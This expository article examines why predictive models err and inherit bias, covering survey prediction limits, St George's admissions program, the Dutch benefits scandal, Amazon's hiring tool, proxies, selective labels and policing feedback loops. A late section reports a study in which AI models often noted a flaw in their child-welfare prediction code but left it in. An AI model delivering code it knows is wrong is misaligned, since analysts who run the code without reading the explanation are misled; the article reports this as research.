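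Each new feature gives the model more to learn, so asking still more questions, as these stories seem to suggest, may not improve its predictions. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even a model with 1,000 features, in which only pairs of features can interact, would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. The Challenge provided 2,121 families to learn from. Adding features would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error by as much or more. Learning error would fall with data on more families, though irreducible error would stay the same.

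### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Six outcomes cover only a small part of a person's life. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, October 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a single-feature regression was 0.01.

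Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The *R*² was 0.53 for household income and 0.62 for the child's height, though a model that used only the child's sex and height at age 9 predicted height about as well as the complex one. Cantrell and colleagues also caution that they were predicting six years ahead, while social service agencies often predict weeks or months ahead and usually have records on far more people.

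*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that tested the effect of having data on more people. The 147 participating researchers predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used government registers covering almost six million people, and others used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382. Models were scored on F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76.

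Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflated the survey model's score. But when the organizers compared the two models on the same people, the register model still had larger errors. The survey's main advantage was that it included a question about whether people intended to have children. A model using only that answer scored 0.64, so for this outcome one relevant question was more useful than decades of administrative records on an entire country.

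Chance accounts for some of the remaining error. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, miscarriage and failed contraception for people whose intentions were fully known, and found that the best possible score on the survey would be between 0.86 and 0.94. The actual models fell well short, so better data could still help. The simulation left out chance in other parts of life, such as losing a job or a partner, so the true best possible score is probably lower.

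Other kinds of data have predicted other outcomes better. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used essays of about 250 words that British children born in 1958 had written at age 11, imagining themselves at 25. A language model turned the essays into numbers, which Wolfram combined with genetic data and teachers' assessments. Together, these data predicted cognitive ability with an *R*² of 0.7 and explained 38% of the differences in how much education people eventually got. Standard sociological variables predicted about as poorly as they had in the Challenge.

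Low accuracy in one survey therefore doesn't show that there is a fixed limit on what anyone can predict. The figure for cognitive ability is close to what repeating a good test would achieve, but it is partly a measurement of the child at the time rather than a forecast. The figure for education is a forecast over about two decades, and it leaves 62% of the variation unexplained. For such accuracy, an organization would also have to collect people's DNA and childhood essays, which few people would accept from a lender.

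### What people leave out

Defenders of models reply that people overlook relevant facts too, and pay attention to irrelevant ones. Watney cites evidence that judges penalize overweight defendants and that football results affect their decisions. Lundberg and colleagues point out that the formula for squared error also applies to human predictions. A loan officer who reads only the lender's two features has the same irreducible error as the model, and probably more learning error.

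A loan officer, however, can ask the applicant about work. Human judgment is therefore valuable when a fact missing from the model is easy to find and matters a great deal, as it would have been in most Robodebt cases. It is less clear that people use such facts well when they have to weigh many of them. Judges who see things that aren't recorded in any file don't always make better decisions as a result.

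### When leaving features out improves a model

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, who showed why a hospital might drop past costs from its model, give a similar example from policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily. An offense there is more likely to lead to arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested for any future offense. A model that predicts arrests using both neighborhood and past arrests will therefore give a higher score to the person who has probably offended less.

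In simulations where neighborhood had little effect on whether people offended, leaving it out of the model made predictions of arrest worse but predictions of crime better. If neighborhood strongly affects offending, the model should keep it. Nobody can tell from arrest records alone how strong that effect is.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (May 2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel tested a practical way to choose what information a model keeps. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, and then biased those scores in favor of men. One model learned from about 1,000 numbers that a language model had extracted from the application texts. Another used 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades and work experience. A third used both sets.

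The models with the extracted numbers predicted the biased scores better. The model with only the staff's measures predicted the original scores best, and it selected stronger classes with more women. The extracted numbers revealed an applicant's sex almost perfectly, which let the other models reproduce the bias. At the largest bias tested, the model using only those numbers admitted almost no women.

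Leaving out relevant information can also skew a model's scores. Before the researchers added any bias, the model using the extracted numbers gave slightly lower scores to applications rewritten to look male. Models that also had the staff's measures showed almost no gap, which suggests that the first model had been using sex as a substitute for qualifications missing from its data. A model that scores men and women differently may therefore have learned from prejudiced decisions, or it may lack the facts that would explain the difference.

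## How past prejudice gets into a model

In the admissions experiment, researchers biased the labels on purpose. Organizations have also built models to match prejudiced labels they produced themselves. O'Neil's main example is St George's Hospital Medical School in London.

### The program at St George's

In the 1970s, the school's vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, helped to screen its applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors rejected about three-quarters of them on the written application alone, while about 70% of those interviewed received an offer. The first screening therefore mattered most. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and wrote a program to imitate them, hoping to save time and make decisions more consistent.

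*A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how a program for screening applicants was modified until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. The application form did not ask about race, so the program used each applicant's surname and place of birth instead. It deducted 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for being a woman.

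In *A racist episode*, Joe Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer, recalls passing an office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications into a computer. At Collier's request, Evans entered the same candidate as a white man and as a non-white woman. Lower scores were better, and the candidate scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, but 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties added together.

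Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, went to the Commission for Racial Equality, which published its report on February 25, 1988. The school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988). As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

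Sixty people are 3% of the applicants. If the number of interviews was fixed, another 60 people were interviewed in their place, so removing the penalties would have changed about 6% of the decisions. Removing them would also have made the program match the panel less closely. Franglen had defined success as agreement with the panel, so reproducing the panel's prejudice counted as accuracy.

O'Neil writes that the school trained its algorithm on historical data, but according to the British Medical Journal, a person wrote the rules and adjusted them by hand, so staff could read the penalties. An internal review noticed that the program used names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from past admissions data and would make little difference. Collier reports that Evans had raised concerns in 1984 and that a manager told him to keep them confidential. When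 a computer fits a model to past decisions, a penalty like this can arise without anyone writing it.

The prejudice existed before the program, and St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. *A Blot on the Profession* notes that about 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School. St George's was easier to catch because anyone using the program could change two entries and compare the scores, which nobody could do with a selection panel.

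### Nationality as a risk factor in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authorities used nationality as an input to a model for finding incorrect childcare benefit claims. They paid these benefits in advance and calculated the final entitlement later, so they wanted to find mistakes and fraud early. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model the authorities adopted in 2013 scored each application on several dozen risk factors. One was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. The authorities automatically approved low-scoring applications, but suspended payments on high-scoring ones and sent them for review by an official who could not see what had produced the score.

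Part of the model was self-learning, so its rules could change as it processed more cases. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) cite an analysis that found the training data relied heavily on tips from the public. They suggest that people may have been readier to report foreigners than Dutch citizens for the same offense. If so, the records could be misleading even if every label was correct, because foreigners would be overrepresented among the reported offenders.

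Selecting cases for the data partly by their outcome multiplies the odds of that outcome within each group. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong among both Dutch and foreign parents, or odds of 1 to 19. If a foreign parent's wrong claim is three times as likely as a correct one to enter the data, the odds in the records become 3 to 19. A model trained on these records would estimate that about 14% of foreign parents' claims are wrong.

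A high score could have severe consequences. The authorities could demand back all the benefits a family had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature. If an official had labeled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, the authorities presumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them repay in installments. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

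Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and also blames harsh laws, rigid interpretation and pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud checks. Compensation figures don't measure how many people the model harmed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not really victims.

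The discrimination itself is less in doubt. The Dutch cabinet admitted that parents with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to face investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million and called its processing of dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the administration should have deleted its dual nationality records in 2014 but still had them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The administration told regulators that it had stopped using them in the model in October 2018, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

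In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism recommended a halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, NL Times reported.

Deleting the offending field may not be enough in either case, because other recorded facts can reveal much the same thing. For this reason, Amnesty International asks for a ban on using nationality, ethnicity "or proxies thereof".

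### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's experience shows how hard such proxies are to remove. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognize some 50,000 terms from resumes the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

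By 2015 Amazon had realized that its models' ratings for technical jobs favored men. The models penalized resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms. But they also favored verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured", and nobody could guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways.

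Dastin's news report does not say what target variable Amazon's models predicted, and its evidence fits three explanations. People usually conclude, plausibly, that the models had learned prejudice from Amazon's past hiring. But if the models predicted resemblance to past applicants, they could have favored men simply because most of those applicants were men. Isley and colleagues suggest a third explanation. If the data left out some job-relevant fact that was correlated with sex, the models could have used words like "women's" as a substitute for it.

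The harm is also harder to measure than at St George's, where the program worked as intended for years. Amazon's tool often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Why deleting sex or race changes so little

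Suppose that 500 men and 500 women, all equally good candidates, applied to a firm, and its prejudiced managers interviewed 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A model trained to predict these decisions from sex alone will give men a score of 0.6 and women a score of 0.4.

The firm now deletes sex from the data. The resumes still mention clubs, schools and hobbies. Suppose these divide the applicants into two types. Type A has 450 of the men and 50 of the women, and type B has everyone else. The managers had interviewed 270 of the men and 20 of the women in type A, or 290 of its 500 applicants, so the new model gives type A a score of 0.58. By the same arithmetic, type B gets 0.42. The average score is 0.564 for men and 0.436 for women, so 64% of the original gap remains.

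The effect on decisions is even larger. If the firm interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, it will interview 450 men and 50 women, whereas the prejudiced managers had interviewed 200 women. The number of women falls because the managers favored men only some of the time, while the threshold applies their preference consistently.

The remaining gap depends on how well the other features predict sex. If those features put a share *q* of each sex in the right type, the gap in average scores is 0.2 × (2*q* − 1)².

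| Share of each sex in the right type | Score for type A | Score for type B | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (same as using sex) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.162 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.128 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.050 |
| 50% (no information) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A model can infer a person's sex even if no single feature reveals much about it. If three unrelated features each indicate sex correctly 80% of the time, the majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. A model with 50,000 terms can combine far more features, which is why editing out a few terms gave Amazon so little assurance.

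Some features also reveal a protected characteristic only in combination. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define a proxy as a feature that, in some context, lets a person infer the protected characteristic. Their example comes from a well-known set of German credit records, which contains no single women who wanted a car loan. In those records, anyone who is single and wants a car loan must be a man, although neither fact would prove it alone. If a model approved an applicant for reasons that included these two, the explanation would not mention sex, but it could apply only to men.

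They also prove that, wherever such a proxy exists, a model that uses the protected characteristic and one that does not can make identical decisions about every real person. A rule that only forbids the characteristic as an input would ban the first model and allow the second. The health algorithm that predicted cost would also have complied with such a rule, since its inputs excluded race.

### Measuring the effect of proxies

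Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how prejudiced labels and proxies work together. They used seven data sets, five with tables of facts about people or places and two with medical images. In the training data, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels, such as high income or good credit risk, to unfavorable ones. They left the test data unchanged and trained each model ten times. The models did not use the protected characteristic as an input.

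They measured unfairness mainly by the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, which are the shares of people with a favorable outcome whom the model correctly identifies. To measure the strength of the proxies, they trained a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the other features and calculated its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table gives results for neural networks on the two sets of images (chest disease and skin condition) and for logistic regression on the other six tests.

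| Outcome and characteristic | AUC for the characteristic | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| High income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Low violent crime rate, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| High income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin condition, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
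| Good credit risk, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No reoffending (COMPAS), race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The four tests with the strongest proxies ended with the four largest gaps. In the two tests with the weakest proxies, even changing every favorable label had no statistically significant effect on the gap. Those models could not distinguish the groups well, so the bad labels made them less likely to identify favorable outcomes in both.

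Eight comparisons between very different data sets are weak evidence on their own, so Ceccon and colleagues also removed features one at a time from the income and employment data, starting with those most closely correlated with the protected characteristic. As the proxies weakened, the changed labels had less effect on the gap. This is better evidence that the proxies were responsible, because the rest of the data stayed the same.

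They also tested the common advice to collect more data on disadvantaged groups. Removing a group entirely from the training data made little difference to the gap in most tests. When 20% of the group's favorable labels were wrong, the gap was smaller without the group's data in six of the eight tests, though only for marital status was the improvement larger than the variation between training runs. Collecting more records of prejudiced decisions may therefore not help a group.

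The researchers changed labels at random within each group, which is simpler than real prejudice. For example, a manager may reject mothers but not other women, or penalize women only when hiring for technical jobs. The original labels were also flawed, since those in the COMPAS data come from arrest records. The results show how a known amount of added bias affects a model, but not how much bias real labels contain.

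### Auditing a model and replacing its features

Isley and colleagues derived a formula for how much label bias a model inherits. They started from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send out job applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's race or sex. In one well-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers called back fewer applicants with names such as Lakisha and Jamal than with names such as Emily and Greg. The same test works on a model, and Collier did essentially this at St George's.

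For the master's program described in the previous section, Isley and colleagues used language models to make a male and a female version of each application. They changed the names, pronouns, titles and family terms, as well as references to organizations such as fraternities. The bias is the average difference between the scores of the two versions. If the prejudice in the labels depends only on sex, then

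bias = *b*₀ + (*B*ₘ − *B*𝒻) × *D*.

*B*ₘ and *B*𝒻 are the average amounts that prejudice adds to men's and women's labels. *D* is the difference between the two versions in the probability that the applicant is a man, given the features the model uses. *b*₀ is the bias the model would have with sound labels. In the hiring example, *b*₀ is zero, prejudice adds 0.2 more to men's labels than to women's, and *D* is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. The formula gives 0.16, which is the difference between the scores for type A and type B.

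The admissions model that used numbers extracted from the application texts had a *D* of 0.91, so it reproduced nearly all the bias in its labels. Admissions officers scored applicants from 4 to 20. When the researchers added an average of one point to men's scores and subtracted one from women's, the labels favored men by two points. The formula predicts that the model would favor the male version of an application by about 1.2 points, after allowing for a *b*₀ of −0.64.

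Isley and colleagues tried hiding the signs of applicants' sex before extracting the numbers, for example by replacing "he" with "they", but a model could still identify applicants' sex with an AUC of 0.81. Some statistical methods instead remove everything correlated with sex from the features. If they succeed, the program must admit men and women in proportion to how many of each applied, even if one group is better qualified.

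Another method takes a weighted average of the scores for both versions of each application. This guarantees a bias of zero on the correspondence test, but it admitted far fewer women than the researchers' own solution. The correction penalized women because the original model had slightly favored them when the labels were sound.

Isley and colleagues' solution, rubric embeddings, used only the 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored every application on each criterion. A model could identify an applicant's sex from these scores with an AUC of only 0.62. Models trained on the scores showed almost no bias on the correspondence test at any level of prejudice in the labels. The classes these models selected were also the best qualified and most evenly balanced of any method tested.

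The design probably favored the rubric, because the staff whose scores counted as correct had also helped choose the criteria. If staff had prejudiced ideas about what makes a good applicant, a rubric would preserve those ideas.

A rubric also cannot protect against prejudice that works through a legitimate criterion. In another test, Isley and colleagues biased the labels in favor of people who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still showed no bias on the correspondence test and admitted more balanced classes than the model using extracted numbers. But the quality of its classes fell as the advantage given to those fields grew, because field of study was one of the criteria. Rubrics take a lot of work to build. The researchers sat in on admissions committee discussions to develop theirs, and have tried it on only one program.

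### How far O'Neil's claim holds

O'Neil claims that all algorithms are probably prejudiced unless somebody has treated them, because society is full of implicit bias, so historical data will be too, and models will automate it. According to the formula, a model inherits prejudice only if its labels favor one group and its features reveal who belongs to that group. Features usually reveal this to some extent, and even the weakest proxies in Ceccon and colleagues' tests had an AUC of 0.68. Whether O'Neil is right therefore depends mainly on how often the labels are prejudiced.

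In all eight tests, the models trained on the original labels were better at identifying favorable outcomes in the advantaged group. This seems to support O'Neil, but the gaps ranged from 0.01 to 0.36, and two were smaller than the variation between training runs. Fairness researchers tend to use these data sets because the groups in them differ. A gap in true positive rates can arise without prejudice when more people in one group have the outcome, as it did in the COMPAS dispute.

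The master's program is a counterexample to O'Neil's claim. After adjusting for the 396 criteria, Isley and colleagues found that the admissions officers scored men 0.17 points higher than women, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.41, which is not clear evidence of prejudice in either direction. Yet an untreated model trained on those scores had the *b*₀ of −0.64, give or take 0.56. Its bias toward women apparently came from missing information and was the opposite of what O'Neil's claim would suggest.

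Caleb Watney worries that claims like O'Neil's encourage "bias fatalism", the belief that bias is inevitable and so not worth fighting. O'Neil proposes monitoring models and correcting them, which is not fatalistic. But the evidence supports a narrower claim than hers. Nobody should assume that an untested model is neutral, particularly if its labels are people's judgments of other people, but only testing can show which group it will favor and by how much.

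This also applies to an employer that asks a general-purpose language model to rate resumes. The model has not learned from that employer's past decisions, so fair decisions in the past would not show that its ratings are fair. The employer could run a correspondence experiment, for example by having the model score male and female versions of each resume, but equal scores would not rule out every kind of discrimination. A model that overvalued economics degrees would still reduce women's chances if fewer women than men held them.

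## When past decisions shape the data

At St George's, the labels were biased because the selection panel was. Even honestly recorded labels can mislead, because an earlier decision may have determined who has a label or changed the outcome that the label records.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

With a threshold of 0.25, the lender in the loan example refuses everyone who has missed a household bill. It soon learns which of its borrowers default (its false negatives), but it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid (its false positives). Researchers call such repayment outcomes selective labels, because they exist only for people who received a certain treatment, in this case a loan.

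These mistakes can last. Suppose a large employer comes to town, and the default rate among people with higher incomes and a missed bill falls from 30% to 10%. Lending to them would now be profitable, but the lender has no recent loans from this group, so retraining the model on recent data cannot reveal the change.

Selective labels can also make people look safer than they are. Half of the 100 past borrowers in this group had steady jobs and a default rate of 10%, while the other half defaulted at a rate of 50%. Suppose loan officers had asked about work, kept no record of the answers, and lent only to the people with steady jobs. The data would show five defaults in 50 loans, and a model trained on it would give the whole group a score of 0.1. If the lender then replaced its loan officers with the model and lent to all 100, it would expect 10 defaults and get 30. Testing the model on past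 loans would not reveal the problem, because the officers had selected those borrowers too.

Employers and courts have the same problem. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that a hiring algorithm gets feedback only on people the employer hired, and that reoffending is known only for released prisoners.

The lender could fill the gap in its data by lending to a random few of the people it would normally refuse. If the default rate is still 30%, a hundred such loans would cost it 90 units in defaults, while refusing them all would cost it 70 units in lost customers. The information would therefore cost 20 units, which a bank might well accept. A judge would find it much harder to justify releasing dangerous defendants at random.

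### Outcomes that a decision changed

A child-welfare hotline has a different problem. It can record whether anyone calls again about a child within six months, whatever it did about the earlier call. But if the agency investigated and the family got help, that help may be why nobody called again, and the child then looks low-risk in the records. This effect of past decisions on the outcomes a model learns from is called decision dependency.

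In this invented example, the agency has received 200 calls. Half concern families with earlier referrals, and it investigated most of those.

| Earlier referrals | Calls | Investigated | Another call, if investigated | Another call, if not | Another call, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 80 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20% |
| No | 100 | 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 28% |

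A model trained on the overall outcomes would give families with earlier referrals a score of 0.2 and the others 0.28. An agency that used it to decide whom to investigate would rank the families in the wrong order, because without an investigation, those with earlier referrals are twice as likely to be the subject of another call.

Let *T* be 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it did not, *X* the features and *Y* the recorded outcome. *Y*(0) is the outcome that would have followed without an investigation, and *Y*(1) is the outcome with one. Every child has both in principle, but the agency can observe only one of them. The ordinary model estimates

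E[*Y* | *X*] = P(*T* = 1 | *X*) E[*Y*(1) | *X*, *T* = 1] + P(*T* = 0 | *X*) E[*Y*(0) | *X*, *T* = 0].

For families with earlier referrals, this is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.2. The forecast is correct if the agency keeps investigating 80% of these families. But the person answering the phone needs to know E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the risk if nobody investigates.

The direction of the error depends on which outcome the model predicts. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling a patient in a treatment program can raise medical costs while improving the patient's health. Because of the program, a model that predicts cost could therefore rate its patients as higher risk, while one that predicts illness could rate them as lower risk.

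### When untreated cases are enough

In the example, the simplest correction is to train only on the calls that the agency did not investigate, which gives the right answers of 60% and 30%. Zhang and Coston set out when this works:

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y*(0) | *X*, *T* = 0] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0].

The equality on the right requires that the recorded outcome of an uninvestigated child is *Y*(0), and that investigating one child does not affect another's outcome. The equality on the left requires conditional ignorability, meaning that among children with the same features, those the agency investigated would have had the same risk without an investigation as those it did not investigate. The agency must also have left some children of every relevant type uninvestigated, because otherwise there would be no outcomes to learn from for that type.

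Conditional ignorability is the hardest of these to defend. Suppose call workers had heard something alarming in the background of many calls and chosen the 80 investigations on that basis. Without help, 56 of those 80 children might have been the subject of another call, compared with only 4 of the 20 whom the workers did not investigate. The true risk would still be 60%, but a model trained on the 20 would estimate it at 20%. The agency cannot tell from its recorded data which situation it is in, because nobody knows what would have happened to the 80 without help.

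Another method, which relies on the same assumptions, gives each uninvestigated call a weight of 1/P(*T* = 0 | *X*) and investigated calls a weight of zero. For families with earlier referrals, the weight is 1/0.2, or 5, so the 12 repeat calls count as 60 out of 100.

### What the mistake does to real records

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), Coston, Mishler and colleagues tested the correction on more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained one model on all recorded outcomes and another only on outcomes for children the county had not investigated. They argued that conditional ignorability was plausible because the county's data had more than 1,000 features per call and contained most of the information the call workers used.

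The ordinary model looked better on the usual test against recorded outcomes, but that test contains the same mistake as the model. The researchers therefore used a doubly robust estimate, which starts with a prediction of *Y*(0) for everybody and corrects it with the weighted errors among the uninvestigated cases. If a model had predicted a risk of 50% for the families with earlier referrals in the example, it would have expected 10 repeat calls among the 20 uninvestigated families instead of 12. Each of the two calls it missed has a weight of 5, so the correction adds 10 to the 50 calls predicted for all these families and gives the correct total of 60. The method works if either the predictions or the weights are right. On this test, the model trained on uninvestigated children was better, and the ordinary model underestimated risk.

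Later decisions by social workers support that result. The county eventually removed some of the children from their homes, presumably the ones in most danger. If the county had investigated the same share of calls as before, about half, the ordinary model would have screened out nearly 50% of these children, compared with 27% for the corrected model. The ordinary model was slightly worse than guessing at identifying them, with an AUC of 0.48, while the corrected model scored 0.62. Neither score is good, though Coston and colleagues had trained both models to predict repeat calls, not removals.

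Decision dependency can also produce false evidence of unfairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where a model perfectly predicts who will fail an exam without a tutor, and everyone with a tutor passes. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose 40 of 100 boys would fail without help, and 20 of them get a tutor. Then 80 boys pass, including 20 whom the model had flagged, so its false positive rate appears to be 25% for boys and zero for girls. An auditor might conclude that the model is biased against boys, even though all its predictions were correct.

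### Whether AI models notice the problem

Analysts tend to adopt an AI agent's choice of outcome, so it matters whether the agent detects this problem without being prompted. In a November 2026 study, Zhang and Coston asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write code for predicting repeat calls about children, patients' health care costs, and jobseekers' earnings. The correct target was the outcome that would occur without an investigation, care program or training course, respectively. They varied the instructions in seven ways and collected 9,240 responses. They tested six models in August and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

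The table gives the share of responses whose code used a valid method for three of the seven prompts.

| Instructions | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
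| Exact target, assumption and method | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models could evidently handle the problem, since a few sentences in ordinary language were enough to get them to use a valid method. Without those sentences, the result depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 used a valid method in 24 of 30 child-welfare responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, while the other three newer models did so in only 3 of 90 combined. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because the data came from a job-training study that is famous in research on cause and effect.

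Many responses described the problem but left it in the code. Without a hint, the newer models did this in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of health responses and 14% of employment responses. Of the 86 such child-welfare responses, 63 warned that the code would not predict what happens without an investigation. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would not have learned of the problem.

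The models' answers are partly excusable because the literal task in the child-welfare prompt was to model repeat calls, and the ordinary method does that. But according to the prompt, the resulting model would inform screening decisions, and investigated families in the data had received counseling and home visits. A careful human analyst should have noticed the conflict.

Correct code may still rest on an unstated assumption. When Zhang and Coston told the models only to train on untreated cases, 21% of the newer models' valid responses and 2% of the older models' named any assumption behind the method. Zhang and Coston did not run the code. They used an AI judge to score it, and its verdicts on the newer models' code matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 checked cases. Two of the three data sets were synthetic, so performance on an agency's real records could differ.

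### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Police decisions affect labels too. A model that aims to predict crime usually learns from arrests or police reports, which include only the offenses somebody noticed. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, review how much this affects racial differences in arrests. The limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. Drug crime is different, because white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, according to surveys, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses.

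Fogliato and colleagues then asked how hidden offenses could change the COMPAS findings. Suppose white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but police missed more of their offenses, so that another 12 in every 100 white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. Their formulas, applied to ProPublica's figures, give a white false positive rate between 4% and 29%, depending on which defendants escaped arrest, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The white false negative rate would be between 37% and 60%, compared with 28% for Black defendants. The error rates would therefore still differ even if both groups reoffended equally often. The calculation assumes no false arrests and no hidden offenses among Black defendants, which the researchers call implausible but adopt for simplicity.

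### How a feedback loop could work

Police departments also use models to decide where to patrol. If officers find more crime where they patrol more, the model's predictions will influence its next batch of data.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016, copied in the AI Incident Database), Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined this using drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey let them estimate drug use without relying on police records. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

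Lum and Isaac fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor, and noted where it would have sent officers each day in 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, but it reproduced the bias in the records even without feedback. To simulate feedback, the researchers then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city grew over the year.

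PredPol's defenders objected that it did not predict drug crime and that it used crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum answered that the Oakland data also included reports without an arrest, and that willingness to report crime also varies between neighborhoods. That is a fair reply about biased records in general, but it does not show that burglary records, for example, are as distorted as drug records.

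Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically how a feedback loop could arise even if the police had no bias. In their simplest model, one officer covers areas A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that color to the urn.

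Suppose both areas have the same amount of crime, the officer finds a crime on every patrol, and the urn starts with one ball of each color. The table shows one possible run.

| Day | Red balls | Black balls | Chance of patrolling A | Officer goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | A |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | |

The officer has a one-half chance of spending the first three days in the same area, twice the chance with a fair coin. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The early draws determine that value, and the officer never learns that the areas are alike.

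If crime rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. Let *x* be the share of black balls, and suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. The chance that the next recorded crime is in B is

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)).

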